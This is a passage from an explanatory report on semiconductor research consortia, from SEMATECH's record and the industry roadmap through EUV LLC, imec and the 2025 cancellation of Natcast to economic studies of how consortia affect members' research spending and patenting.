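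### Members who left and members who stayed

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had strayed from developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies instead. The shift toward equipment companies had made cooperation easier for most members, but LSI Logic and Harris told GAO that they had been more interested in the original plan to use better manufacturing methods to cut costs and raise yields (the share of chips that work).

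The other members were more satisfied. When GAO asked about their returns in 1992, six said they were at least breaking even. One of them, NCR, said it had introduced new technology nine to 12 months earlier because of SEMATECH. AT&T and Texas Instruments said they had broken even or better for the first time in 1991. Digital Equipment, Intel and Rockwell gave examples of benefits but no overall answer.

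Intel estimated that SEMATECH had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, for about $17 million a year. That is more than the $15 million maximum for dues, so it presumably includes other costs, such as assignees. Five years would cost $85 million, so the estimated savings were about two and a half to three and a half times the cost. But companies cannot easily tell which improvements they would have made anyway. Intel and the other members also had a reason to estimate generously, because in 1992 they were asking Congress to renew the subsidy.

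### SEMATECH's part in the American recovery

American chip makers did recover. According to CSIS, in 1988 they held 43 per cent of the world market against 46 per cent for the Japanese, and by 1994 they led by 48 per cent to 36. They also improved their yields. VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with narrowing the gap with Japan, and GAO published its figures for average yields:

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
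|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (%) | 60 | 60 | 67 | 74 | 80 | 84 |
| Japan (%) | 75 | 79 | 81 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Gap (percentage points) | 15 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

The timing does not fit VLSI Research's explanation well. The gap shrank by eight points between 1987 and 1989 and by only two more in the following two years. SEMATECH signed its first research contract with an equipment maker in the spring of 1989, and in early 1991 most of its projects were not due to finish until late that year or 1992. Its meetings may have helped earlier, but American companies must have made much of this improvement by other means.

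Exchange rates also helped. By 1992, processing a wafer cost about the same in the United States as in Japan. VLSI Research attributed this mainly to the stronger yen and higher Japanese costs for labour, land and finance. American companies were also making better use of their equipment.

Another cause was the 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan, which set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips and committed Japan to opening its market to foreign chips. According to Webre, memory prices in the United States tripled overnight. The increase helped the American companies that still sold memory, but it also made Japanese producers profitable again and raised costs for American computer makers. CSIS rates the agreement more highly because it stopped the dumping and let American companies earn enough to invest.

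American companies had also moved into better businesses. Most had abandoned standard memory chips to concentrate on logic chips, such as the processors that run computers. Buyers choose these chips for what they can do, so good design matters more than low manufacturing cost. By early 1992, Reason reported, the United States had 48 per cent of the market for complex logic chips and Japan had 43 per cent, and that market was a third larger than the one for standard memory. Many of the fastest-growing American companies were new, did not belong to SEMATECH and paid others to make their chips. David Mowery, an economist who studied SEMATECH, also stressed new products and cited Japan's long economic slump as another cause.

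The strongest verdicts on both sides come from people with an interest in the matter. Brink Lindsey, who wrote the article in Reason and called SEMATECH "at best irrelevant" to the recovery, was a lawyer for foreign clients in trade cases. One of the two CSIS authors is a trade lawyer who specialises in the chip industry. They compare the recovery to a stool whose three legs are joint research, trade policy and the companies' own investment, and consider it pointless to ask which leg matters most. But a government deciding whether to fund a consortium without the other two needs an answer. SEMATECH accounted for only 5 or 6 per cent of American spending on semiconductor research, and most of the recovery in chips probably had other causes. (Economists also disagree about whether it changed how much its members spent on research.)

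The case that SEMATECH helped is stronger for equipment suppliers. Motorola had expected to equip a new factory mostly with foreign machines, but almost 80 per cent of the machines it ended up with were American. Intel planned to move $150 million of purchases from foreign to American suppliers. Of 26 suppliers that GAO interviewed, 23 said their relations with SEMATECH's members had improved since 1990, when the members agreed to share their plans and performance data with key suppliers. But in 1990, 16 of the 31 suppliers that GAO surveyed were unsure whether SEMATECH would significantly strengthen their industry. Mowery noted that the suppliers also gained from the rise of new chip makers outside Japan, which needed equipment.

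### GAO's lessons and the end of the subsidy

In September 1992, with the first five years of funding about to run out, GAO drew eight lessons for future consortia:

- Companies should lead the consortium and pay at least half of its costs.
- They should study the whole industry, including suppliers, and write an operating plan with realistic goals before they receive public money.
- Senior executives should help to set priorities and follow the work.
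- The consortium should try to improve relations between manufacturers and suppliers, unless this does not suit the industry.
- It should favour projects that make the whole industry more efficient.
- It should consider giving small companies some access, because taxpayers are contributing.
- Nobody should assume that better technology will create more jobs at home, since members also build factories abroad and form alliances with foreign rivals.
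- The government should decide in advance how or when its funding will end.

SEMATECH's officials objected that the lesson about planning neglected flexibility, citing their own shift in focus to suppliers. GAO replied that a consortium can revise its plan. But more planning might not have prevented SEMATECH's early mistake, because SEMATECH underestimated the suppliers' decline even though suppliers had helped to write its first research programme.

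Nobody had settled when the government funding should stop. DARPA wanted to give SEMATECH $80 million in 1993 and then make it compete with universities and other companies for money. SEMATECH's officials feared that this would push them into research that would take ten years to reach a factory, when members wanted results in two or three years. They suggested that the government keep funding SEMATECH until one of its largest members decided to leave. That test would have measured whether SEMATECH was useful to its members, but not whether they still needed public money.

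Congress renewed the funding, but in mid-1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up the subsidy. Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an unwritten understanding in 1987 that a successful SEMATECH would lose its federal money after ten years. GAO's *SEMATECH Enhanced Disclosure* (1995) asked the consortium to state in its accounts that it would not seek certain government funding after December 1996, because the change would significantly affect its revenue and number of members. According to Flamm and Wang, the subsidy ended by mutual agreement in the 1996 fiscal year. Moore remembered that the industry's decision not to ask for more money surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own". He put the government's total contribution by the time the subsidy ended at about $850 million.

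## Chip consortia after SEMATECH's subsidy ended, 1996 to 2026

After the federal subsidy ended in 1996, SEMATECH's members kept paying for work that none of them could do alone. They wanted suppliers to be ready for larger wafers and the whole industry to agree on when it would need each new generation of machines. Many of the best suppliers were foreign, so the members dropped the rule that only American companies could join.

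### Larger wafers and foreign members

Leading factories in the mid-1990s used wafers 200 mm across, and the industry wanted to move to 300 mm. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area, so each pass through the machines yields more than twice as many chips. But every machine in a factory has to handle the same wafer size, so the suppliers all had to be ready together, and a supplier that built 300 mm equipment early might find no customers.

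Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, recounts that SEMATECH decided in 1995 to tackle the switch together with foreign chip makers. In 1998 it formed International SEMATECH for its growing number of joint projects, and a year later the consortium reorganised under that name. The Defense Department encouraged the change, which was easier to defend politically now that American chip makers had recovered. Flamm's account is favourable, but he was one of the officials who devised the policy.

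In 2004 SEMATECH moved a range of manufacturing projects into a new body, the International Semiconductor Manufacturing Initiative, and kept its most advanced research, such as lithography, for full members. Nine companies, including Intel, IBM, Samsung and Texas Instruments, belonged to both organizations. Others joined only the new body and had no access to the advanced research. GAO had suggested a cheaper membership tier in 1992 to help small American companies, but this one attracted large foreign firms such as Taiwan's TSMC and Japan's Panasonic. NEC, which SEMATECH had turned away in 1988, also joined.

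By then SEMATECH did little research in its own buildings. It mainly brought suppliers and members together on projects elsewhere, organised standards for equipment and software, and managed the industry's roadmap. Its budget was about $140 million a year, down from $200 million at the start. It still had some public support, since Texas and New York both subsidised the facilities they hosted.

### How the roadmap worked

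Chip makers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node and name it by a length, such as 250 nanometres, that shrinks from one node to the next. Before they had a roadmap, companies timed their research by Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Flamm explains that each company kept to this pace because it believed its competitors would, although the pace was not necessarily the most profitable one.

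The roadmap replaced this guess with a detailed plan. Chip makers and their suppliers agreed on when the next node should enter production and worked out what each manufacturing step would need by that date. They also identified "showstoppers", the problems that could delay the whole schedule, so that companies could put more research into them.

For example, a company that made light-sensitive coatings could look up how fine a pattern its product would have to hold and by which year. It could expect the matching lithography machines to be ready at about the same time. Chip makers such as Intel and Texas Instruments revealed what they would need and when, which their suppliers had to know anyway, but not how they planned to set up their production lines or use the new machines.

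Work on a national semiconductor roadmap began with a federal advisory council's workshop, whose report appeared in 1992. SEMATECH led the work from then on, and the first official national roadmap followed in 1994. After the 1997 edition the roadmap became international, with sponsors in the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. Flamm knew of no other high-technology industry in which all the world's major producers coordinated new manufacturing methods in such detail.

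Antitrust authorities would normally be suspicious of rivals who agree on a timetable, but Flamm credits the National Cooperative Research Act with protecting the roadmap. Some companies repeatedly called for longer gaps between nodes to improve profits, and several editions of the roadmap tentatively scheduled a slower pace for later years. Nobody acted on this, because companies had no way to hold each other to the schedule, and one that slowed down alone would lose sales to faster rivals.

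### Whether the roadmap sped up new chips

In 1992 SEMATECH set a goal of cutting the time between nodes from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still assumed three years, but the 250-nanometre node arrived a year earlier than predicted, and the 1997 edition adopted the two-year gap. Chip prices began to fall much faster at about the same time. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 40 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62 per cent a year from 1995 to 1999. For DRAM, the standard memory chip, the annual rate of decline rose from 8 to 53 per cent.

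Flamm estimated that cheaper manufacturing accounted for about half of the fall in microprocessor prices, and that the faster arrival of new nodes accounted for between a sixth and a third of that half. The rest of the fall came from better designs and other causes, possibly including thinner profit margins as competition increased.

A figure like a third can arise if each node halves the cost of a transistor. Over six years, the cost halves twice if nodes arrive every three years and three times if they arrive every two, so the faster pace accounts for one halving in three. Since manufacturing explains only half of the total fall, the shorter gap explains between a twelfth and a sixth of it. Flamm thinks this understates the effect, because smaller transistors also tend to be faster and the calculation leaves that gain out of manufacturing's contribution.

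These figures measure the value of the faster pace, whatever caused it. Flamm believes the roadmap changed the pace but accepts that growing global competition gave companies good reason to hurry. The roadmap's effect is also hard to isolate because the industry beat the 1994 edition's dates before any edition called for a two-year gap. SEMATECH had set its own two-year goal earlier, so the consortium may have influenced its suppliers more than the published roadmap did. Most likely, competition set the pace and the roadmap helped suppliers keep up, which mattered because one late supplier could delay everyone.

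### Chip makers pay national laboratories for a new kind of lithography

Lithography was the step most likely to hold up the schedule. Printing finer patterns generally requires light of a shorter wavelength, and chip makers could see that they would eventually need very different machines. One candidate was extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass both absorb it, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

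Three American national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley, worked on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography until the government cut their funding for it in 1996. The following year, Intel, Motorola and AMD formed EUV LLC to pay the laboratories to continue. Other chip makers, including IBM, joined later, and the members planned to spend about $250 million. EUV LLC had a much narrower job than SEMATECH. It had to show that the method could work and then license the results to equipment makers, who would develop machines for sale. The members did not have to reveal anything about their own factories.

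Choosing the equipment makers was more contentious because American government laboratories had done the research. ASML, a Dutch company, gained access after making commitments to the US government, while its Japanese rivals stayed outside. In 2001 the laboratories completed a full prototype, and ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, one of the two American lithography companies that SEMATECH had supported.

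Turning the prototype into a machine reliable enough for a factory took most of the next two decades. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to put more than €1 billion into ASML's research and bought shares in the company. Chip makers began using EUV in volume at the end of the 2010s, and ASML became the only supplier of the machines. EUV LLC achieved its technical aim but did not rebuild an American lithography industry. It also produced a large spillover, because Samsung and TSMC, which led in adopting the machines, had never been members.

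### imec and the choice of projects

SEMATECH's members all paid into a common programme, whereas companies at imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, choose which projects to join and pay for. The regional government of Flanders founded imec in 1984, and university researchers work there alongside company engineers. According to Flamm, imec's budget almost quintupled between 1996 and 2006. By 2005 it was about $280 million, twice SEMATECH's. About 70 per cent of imec's budget in 2000 and 2001 came from contract research for individual companies.

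imec also settles the question of ownership separately for different kinds of result. When a company's engineers help to produce a result in a shared programme, that company and imec can own it jointly, and each can use it without asking the other. imec licenses other results from the programme to all the partners in it, but none of them can exclude the rest. If a company wants to adapt the shared work to its own production line, it can pay for a separate project and keep those results to itself.

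Several chip makers can join an imec programme on, for example, a new insulating material, and all of them can use the general findings about how to deposit it. One of them can then pay imec to fit the material into its own manufacturing process without its rivals seeing that work. SEMATECH's members had to do this last step in their own facilities. Because imec offers both shared and private work, companies do not need to agree on a single boundary between the two. The arrangement depends on their trusting imec's staff, who may work on a shared programme and on several rivals' private projects.

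Flanders had hoped that imec would create a Belgian chip industry, but Flamm was unimpressed by its progress toward that goal. In the mid-2000s Belgium still had no major factory for chips or chip-making equipment. imec had produced 20 spin-off companies by 2002, but only a few were closely related to chip manufacturing and none had become a major firm. Chip makers did value the research, and SEMATECH copied imec's model by starting a joint programme with the University of Texas. Chip makers could also join other partnerships. IBM, for instance, ran one in New York State, to which companies such as Samsung, Toshiba and AMD sent engineers in return for a share of the results.

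### The 450 mm wafer and the end of SEMATECH

In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC called for another increase in wafer size, to 450 mm. The proportional gain in area would be the same as in the move to 300 mm, but fewer companies were now building the most advanced factories, so equipment makers would have to redesign everything for a handful of customers. Many suppliers also felt they had waited too long to earn back what they had spent on 300 mm.

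The three companies joined IBM and GlobalFoundries in a consortium in Albany, New York, which the state announced in 2011. Its members were the largest buyers of equipment, but they could not make the investment profitable for their suppliers. EUV was also competing for the same engineers and money. ASML suspended its 450 mm work in 2013, the chip makers lost interest, and the consortium wound down a few years later. The industry stayed with 300 mm wafers. A wide range of chip makers had wanted the earlier move to 300 mm, which SEMATECH helped organise, so a consortium could coordinate the timing.

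SEMATECH began moving to Albany in the early 2000s, drawn by New York State's generous subsidies and shared laboratories, and moved its headquarters there in 2010. Meanwhile, fewer of its members needed its most advanced research. AMD gave up its factories in 2009, and Texas Instruments stopped developing its own leading-edge manufacturing processes for digital chips. Intel and Samsung, which still made such chips, eventually left as well. The State University of New York's Polytechnic Institute absorbed what remained of SEMATECH in 2015.

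### Natcast and the National Semiconductor Technology Center

A worldwide chip shortage soon revived American interest in a national consortium. A 2021 law required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center and operate it as a public-private consortium. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for the center and related research.

The Department of Commerce decided that an independent non-profit should run the center. No suitable body existed, so in 2023 the department appointed a five-person committee to choose trustees, who incorporated the organisation that became Natcast. In January 2025 the department announced a ten-year agreement worth up to $6.3 billion, on top of $1.1 billion for work on chip packaging. The total of up to $7.4 billion was more than eight times what the federal government had given SEMATECH, before adjusting for inflation.

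Natcast planned to open shared facilities where paying members could test new materials and devices before committing a factory to them. It registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), and awarded $825 million to a non-profit in New York to run a centre for EUV research. The centre opened in Albany in July 2025, according to Reuters' *US Commerce voids Biden's $7.4 billion semiconductor research grant deal*, and a prototyping facility in Arizona was due to follow by 2028.

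A month after the Albany opening, the new administration ended the arrangement. Commerce Secretary Lutnick (2025) wrote to Natcast's chief executive on 25 August that the department had created Natcast illegally, that the agreement had therefore never had legal force, and that the department would not abide by it. Natcast dismissed all its employees and closed in September.

### The legal case and the objections to it

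The department relied on the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945. Under this law, a federal agency may "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if another law specifically authorises it. Congress had been concerned that agencies were using corporations to spend public money beyond its oversight. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) sets out the Justice Department's argument in three steps:

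- The CHIPS Act did not authorise the corporation. It called for a consortium but did not mention a new company to run it, although elsewhere the same Act told the Energy Secretary to set up a non-profit corporation.
- Commerce established Natcast, even though private individuals signed the papers. It picked the committee that chose the trustees and gave the trustees a 249-page guidebook with draft bylaws, which they largely followed. One trustee had helped plan the center as an adviser to the previous Commerce Secretary.
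- Natcast acted as an agency. It existed to do a job that Congress had given to Commerce, it started with nothing but federal money, and Commerce could approve or reject some of its projects.

The best argument against the opinion's conclusion comes from the opinion itself, which reports that the same office had earlier advised Commerce, informally and with strong warnings about the legal risk, that Natcast's creation was lawful. That advice drew on a 2006 opinion about a foundation whose directors were to be chosen in a similarly indirect way. In 2025 the office decided that the relevant passages of the 2006 opinion were wrong and withdrew them. The office gave little weight to Natcast's reliance on the agreement, partly because Natcast had drawn only $50 million and partly because its leaders had known how it came about. The opinion guides the executive branch but is not a court ruling.

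Congress had authorised a public-private consortium, as Natcast (2025) reminded its members in September. That does not answer the objection under the 1945 Act, because Commerce could have run a consortium itself or asked an existing organisation to do so. The Act restricts agencies from creating or acquiring corporations, but does not stop them from funding independent ones. SEMATECH's members had incorporated it themselves before Congress approved any money, and they paid half its costs.

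Lutnick also accused the previous administration of filling Natcast with its own officials, and the Department of Commerce quoted him calling it a "semiconductor slush fund". This charge is weaker than the legal argument because his count of former officials includes people who had sat on the department's industrial advisory committee, which naturally drew members from the chip industry. GAO notes that Natcast's board had members from industry and universities. But the adviser who became a trustee had moved directly from planning the center to helping oversee it.

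The office did not resolve the harder question of how much control an agency may keep over a body like Natcast, because it had already found the creation of Natcast unlawful. Keeping significant control may itself break the 1945 Act, but giving it up may hand public powers to a private company, which the Constitution limits. Natcast had 200 members but could not survive a month without the government. Goetzel, in a Harvard Kennedy School account of the closure, says governments should build independent bodies that private funders would support if public money stopped, and should be wary of getting deeply involved in staffing them.

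### What Commerce did next

GAO reported in August 2026 that the change had led to the loss of at least two years of planning time. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for closing costs such as leases.

In April 2026 Commerce issued a new charter under which it will run the center itself. GAO found that the charter repeated the law's requirements without explaining how Commerce would meet them. The charter lists the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation as members, but Commerce officials said in May that they had not yet spoken to any of them. The law requires the center's research to follow a national strategy, which the charter does not mention. Commerce was also supposed to set up an investment fund in partnership with the private sector, but it began inviting companies to apply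 for investments without consulting the private sector and had no timetable for consulting it.

The Semiconductor Research Corporation, through which chip companies had funded university research since 1982, also had an award canceled. In January 2025 Commerce awarded it $285 million for an institute on digital twins, computer models of a machine or factory that engineers update with live data and use to improve the real one. More than 100 companies and academic institutions had joined by December 2025, when Commerce ended the award because it did not fit the administration's priorities. The institute closed in February 2026, and the corporation laid off more than two-thirds of its staff.

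Commerce ended this award "for convenience", which lets the government withdraw without showing that the other side did anything wrong. It did not claim that the award was illegal. Natcast's agreement had left out the usual clause allowing this, and Lutnick had objected that the omission constrained later administrations. The institute's fate shows why a consortium would want such protection, since its members are asked to plan years of joint research that the government could otherwise end at will.

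Lofgren and Stevens (2025), senior Democrats on the House science committee, protested that the corporation had won the award in a fair competition and had a long record of working with industry. They warned that few companies would want a partner that cancelled its commitments "on a whim". They also objected to the consortia's replacement. Since September 2025, Commerce has invited individual companies to propose research and told them it may want shares, royalties or rights to their inventions in return. Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, calls this a "venture-capital approach". Lofgren and Stevens expect it to attract start-ups short of money and deter established chip makers.

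The approach may earn the government a return, but it does not require the companies to share anything with each other. By July 2026 Commerce had made three such awards, worth a combined $900 million, and had announced plans to give nine quantum-computing companies about $2 billion. *Ranking Member Lofgren Calls Out Trump Admin for Illegal Use* (2026), from Zoe Lofgren's office, argues that the quantum awards are unlawful because Congress provided the money for microelectronics research. GAO did not conclude that they were unlawful, but it found no public explanation of how the awards fit the programmes Congress had required.

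Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a detailed plan for the center within a year, by August 2027. Its awards in autumn 2026 continued to go to individual firms. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) reports that four companies will each do their own research, on subjects such as power chips and materials. In late November, Commerce finalized another award of up to $38 million to Diraq, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

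## Whether consortia make their members more innovative: studies from 1996 to 2022

SEMATECH's members judged it by what it saved them, and politicians by the American share of the chip market. Economists have asked more narrowly whether firms in a consortium do more research, or get more out of it, than they would have on their own. Nobody can observe the same firm inside and outside a consortium at once, so the answers depend on theory and on comparisons with other firms.

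### What theory predicts for two rivals

In 1988 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published a model that much of the later work builds on. In it, two firms make the same product. Each firm first decides how much research to do. Research lowers the firm's cost per unit, but each further saving is more expensive than the last. Each firm then decides how much to produce, and the price falls as their combined output rises.

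Some of each firm's research leaks to the other. The spillover rate, written β, is the share of a cost saving that the rival also gets without paying. If β is 0.2, research that cuts one firm's unit cost by $1 also cuts its rival's by 20 cents. If both firms start with a unit cost of A, and their research saves them x₁ and x₂, firm 1's unit cost becomes:

c₁ = A − x₁ − βx₂

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin compared firms that each set their own research budget with firms that set their budgets together to maximize combined profit. In both cases the firms compete on sales, and β is the same. Joint planning raises research when β is above one half and lowers it when β is below.

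The turning point comes from how the two firms' sales respond to costs. Suppose the price falls by $1 for each extra unit they sell. A firm then sells two thirds of a unit more for every dollar its own cost falls, and one third of a unit less for every dollar its rival's cost falls. If firm 1's research saves it $3 a unit, firm 2 loses one unit of sales. With β at 0.8, firm 2's own cost also falls by $2.40, which gains it 1.6 units, so its sales rise by 0.6 units overall. With β at 0.2, its cost falls by only 60 cents, which gains it 0.4 units, so its sales fall by 0.6 units overall. The gain and the loss cancel when firm 2 gets half the saving.

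Firms that plan their research together consider its effects on each other, which a firm planning alone ignores. The table shows the result in an invented market. The price is $100 minus the number of units sold, each unit costs $60 to make at first, and a firm must spend x² dollars on research to cut that cost by x dollars.

| Spillover rate (β) | Saving from each firm's own research, planning alone | Saving from each firm's own research, planning together |
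|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $10.50 | $6.30 |
| 0.5 | $8.90 | $8.90 |
| 0.8 | $7.00 | $12.50 |

Firms that agree to share all their results raise the spillover rate towards 1. In the later models that Flamm and Wang review, such firms gain the most useful knowledge if they also set their budgets together. They gain the least if each chooses its own contribution, because each waits for the others to pay. SEMATECH fits neither case well, because its members had to pay dues but also ran private projects. The models generally assume that every firm joins, and none includes a subsidy.

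### What SEMATECH did to its members' research spending

Irwin and Klenow tested two hypotheses about SEMATECH in their 1996 study. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, membership obliged firms to spend more on research that benefits the whole industry, so their total research spending should have risen. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stopped paying separately for the same work, so their spending should have fallen.

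To compare a dollar spent at SEMATECH with a dollar spent at home, they defined a firm's "effective" research as:

effective research = own research + (1 + λ) × θ × total dues

Here λ is the government's contribution for each dollar of dues, and θ is how useful a dollar of SEMATECH's research is to the firm compared with a dollar of its own. For example, 14 equal members might each have sales of $1 billion, spend $100 million on research and pay 1 per cent of sales, or $10 million, in dues. The dues total $140 million, which the government doubles to $280 million. If θ is 0.1, SEMATECH's work is worth as much to each member as $28 million of its own research. A member can therefore cut its own research to $72 million and still have as much useful research as before. Including dues, it now spends $82 million, a saving of $18 million.

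Irwin and Klenow compared 71 American companies whose main business was chips, using data from 1970 to 1993. Only six of SEMATECH's 14 original members were among them, because firms such as IBM and AT&T were mainly in other businesses. They measured research intensity, a firm's research spending divided by its sales. The members' average rose from 10.5 per cent before 1988 to 11.4 per cent afterwards, but the other firms' average rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent.

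Some of that difference came from new firms entering the industry, so Irwin and Klenow adjusted for lasting differences between firms, firms' ages, industry-wide changes from year to year and each firm's research intensity the year before. They estimated that membership lowered research intensity by between 1 and 1.8 percentage points. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a cut of 1.4 points, the middle of that range, comes to about $300 million a year. Irwin and Klenow took this as support for the sharing hypothesis and argued that sharing does not justify a subsidy, because firms should be willing to pay for something that saves them money.

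Their formula suggests that the subsidy mattered a good deal. In the simplified case of 14 equal members, a net saving of 1.4 per cent of sales means that SEMATECH replaced research worth 2.4 per cent of sales in return for dues of 1 per cent. Without the government's half of the funding, the same dues would have replaced research worth only 1.2 per cent. On these figures, most of the members' saving would have come from the subsidy rather than from sharing research.

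The study's evidence on other outcomes is less conclusive. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 per cent of sales relative to other firms'. That is several times what a cut in research of this size could explain, so something else must also have raised profits. Irwin and Klenow found no clear effect on investment, and productivity varied too much from year to year to show one.

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. In the main table, the figures for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets were swapped. One estimate, which counted every company equally, was printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points but was actually a fall of 0.01. When larger companies counted for more, the fall was still about 1.5 points, so the evidence for a cut comes mainly from the larger firms.

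The comparison group was also a poor match. All six members made a broad range of chips, but only five of the other 65 companies did. Twelve of the 71 were not directly involved in making chips. The estimates became less stable when Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, although the extra data should have made them more precise. Among the broad chip makers, the estimated long-run effect of membership on research spending was a rise of 2.3 per cent of sales if every firm counted equally and a fall of 8.7 per cent of sales if large firms counted for more. A typical member's entire research budget was not much larger than that fall.

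Flamm and Wang concluded, with strong reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. They disagreed more sharply with Irwin and Klenow's interpretation of the cut. Firms that commit to joint budgets also spend less when spillovers are small, as in the first row of the table above, so a fall in spending does not rule out commitment. It also does not mean that the industry learned less, because members may have stopped duplicating each other's work. These savings could even attract new firms, whose research would add to the total. A subsidy for sharing may still be worthwhile if customers gain more from an invention than the inventor can charge them.

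Two other studies did not use research spending as a measure. In one, Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan calculated the members' rate of return on a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993. This rate shows whether the projects paid off for the members, but not what suppliers, customers and other chip makers gained. A sample of completed projects may also leave out failures.

In a 1996 doctoral dissertation, John Horrigan examined how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Shares rose strongly at members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, AT&T and Hewlett-Packard, but hardly moved at members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and Texas Instruments. Investors may have expected competition to force chip sellers to pass the savings from better manufacturing on to buyers. The result also fits the willingness of IBM and AT&T to share their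 manufacturing knowledge. Horrigan found signs that non-members gained too, which suggests that some of the benefit spilled over.

### The Japanese consortia

Economists learned more from Japan than from the single case of SEMATECH, because the Japanese government had sponsored hundreds of consortia in many industries. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that each additional consortium a firm joined raised its total research spending by about 2 per cent, the opposite of the result for SEMATECH. Firms that joined more consortia were also more productive in their research. (Mariko Sakakibara is not the Sakakibara who described the shared chip laboratory of 1976.)

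Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, argued that firms from the same industry join consortia mainly to split costs, because they know similar things. In this account, firms from different industries have more to teach each other, but each has to do more research of its own to build the absorptive capacity to learn from the others.

Sakakibara followed 155 firms for up to six years before and six years after they joined their first consortium, along with 112 similar firms that had not joined one. Joining lowered a firm's research spending by about 34 per cent when all the members came from one industry, and raised it by about 38 per cent in the most diverse consortia. The average consortium was quite diverse, and joining one raised a firm's spending by 13 per cent after allowing for government subsidies, which slightly reduced what firms spent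 themselves.

Nearly all of SEMATECH's members made chips, so if this explanation is right, they should have cut their spending. The explanation is plausible, but the estimated effects on firms' total research budgets are surprisingly large, since a consortium usually covers only a small part of a large company's work. Sakakibara suggested that the effect was bigger than the earlier 2 per cent because a firm learns most from its first consortium. Firms may also join their first consortium just as they expand into a new field, in which case their spending would have risen anyway.

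Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002) counts patents rather than spending, because more spending does not necessarily produce more inventions. It covers about 145 consortia formed between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese patent office matched each consortium's goals to patent categories, and the two economists counted each member's patent applications in those categories before, during and after the project. They did the same for technologically strong firms that had not joined.

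Members and comparable outsiders both patented more in a consortium's field once it had started, so the government may have been picking fields that were already growing. Members increased their patenting more. Five years after the start, they were filing about 74 per cent more patents than the outsiders. By the eighth year, the gap had shrunk to about 14 per cent, and then it widened again. The average project ended around the time the gap was smallest. Many consortia owned the patents that came directly from their research, so members had a reason to wait until the project was over and then file in their own names. Members may also have needed time to build on what they had learned.

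These large gaps partly reflect differences between the firms that joined and those that did not. In the strictest comparison, which measured each firm against its own average and used American patents, the gain from membership was only about 5 per cent. Japanese firms tended to apply for American patents only on their more promising inventions, because applying was expensive. Sébastien Lechevalier and colleagues later found a larger effect in robot research. ITIF, an American think tank, reported in its *Fact of the Week* (2019) that research productivity rose by 13 per cent at Japanese firms that had joined government consortia.

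Branstetter and Sakakibara also asked which consortia did best. They measured how similar two firms' technology was by how much their patents fell into the same categories, and how directly the firms competed by how often they sold in the same markets. Two firms can be close on one measure but not the other. For example, a camera maker and a chip maker may both patent optical equipment but sell to different customers.

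The results mostly agreed with theory:

- **Technological closeness helped.** In a consortium whose closeness was one standard deviation above the average (a fairly typical difference), members gained about 14 per cent more American patents.
- **Competition in products seemed to hurt.** An equivalent increase in rivalry went with about 8 per cent fewer patents, but this effect disappeared in some versions of the analysis.
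- **Basic research did better than applied research.** An equivalent difference on this scale went with about a third more patents. The scale came from a survey of research managers that covered only some of the consortia.
- **Bigger budgets made little difference.** The authors thought a consortium's design mattered more than its budget, although they could only estimate what each firm had spent.

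Firms from different industries raised their research spending the most, while firms with similar technology gained the most patents. These findings are compatible because spending is an input to research and patents are one of its outputs. A firm with unfamiliar partners may have to spend heavily to understand them, while a firm that already knows the field can use its partners' results at lower cost.

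### How competitors avoid teaching each other

Many consortia are set up so that their members don't learn from each other's research, contrary to what the models assume. For *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, Majewski read the contracts of 142 ventures registered under the National Cooperative Research Act. In 56 of the 128 ventures that Majewski sorted by type, the members paid an outside organisation to do most of the research, and nearly all of these 56 split the cost equally. In another 19, each firm did its own part of the work and kept the rights to it. Only 19 of the 128 let scientists or engineers move between the members' sites.

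Direct competitors were the most likely to outsource the work. The chance of outsourcing was 47 per cent in a typical venture and nearly 72 per cent when rivalry between the members was one standard deviation higher. Competitors were also less willing to exchange staff. Outsourcing lets them share costs and avoid duplicated work without showing each other how they operate, and it prevents members from holding back their best people. The chip companies that paid national laboratories to develop EUV lithography had done this. But the members learn only what the outsider reports, and they lose the direct contact between engineers that SEMATECH's members valued most.

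Majewski could study only the 15 per cent of registered ventures that had submitted their contracts. Officials knew of no reason for these ventures to differ from the rest, but cautious lawyers may have been more likely to submit contracts and may also have written more cautious ones.

### Spillovers and the risk of collusion

*R&D Spillovers through RJV Cooperation* (Banal-Estañol, Duso and colleagues, 2022) examines how other companies' research affects a firm's stock market value. This research can raise the firm's value if the firm learns from it, or lower that value if a competitor uses the research to take its customers. The study covers several hundred American companies from 1985 to 2000, 185 of which belonged to at least one registered research joint venture.

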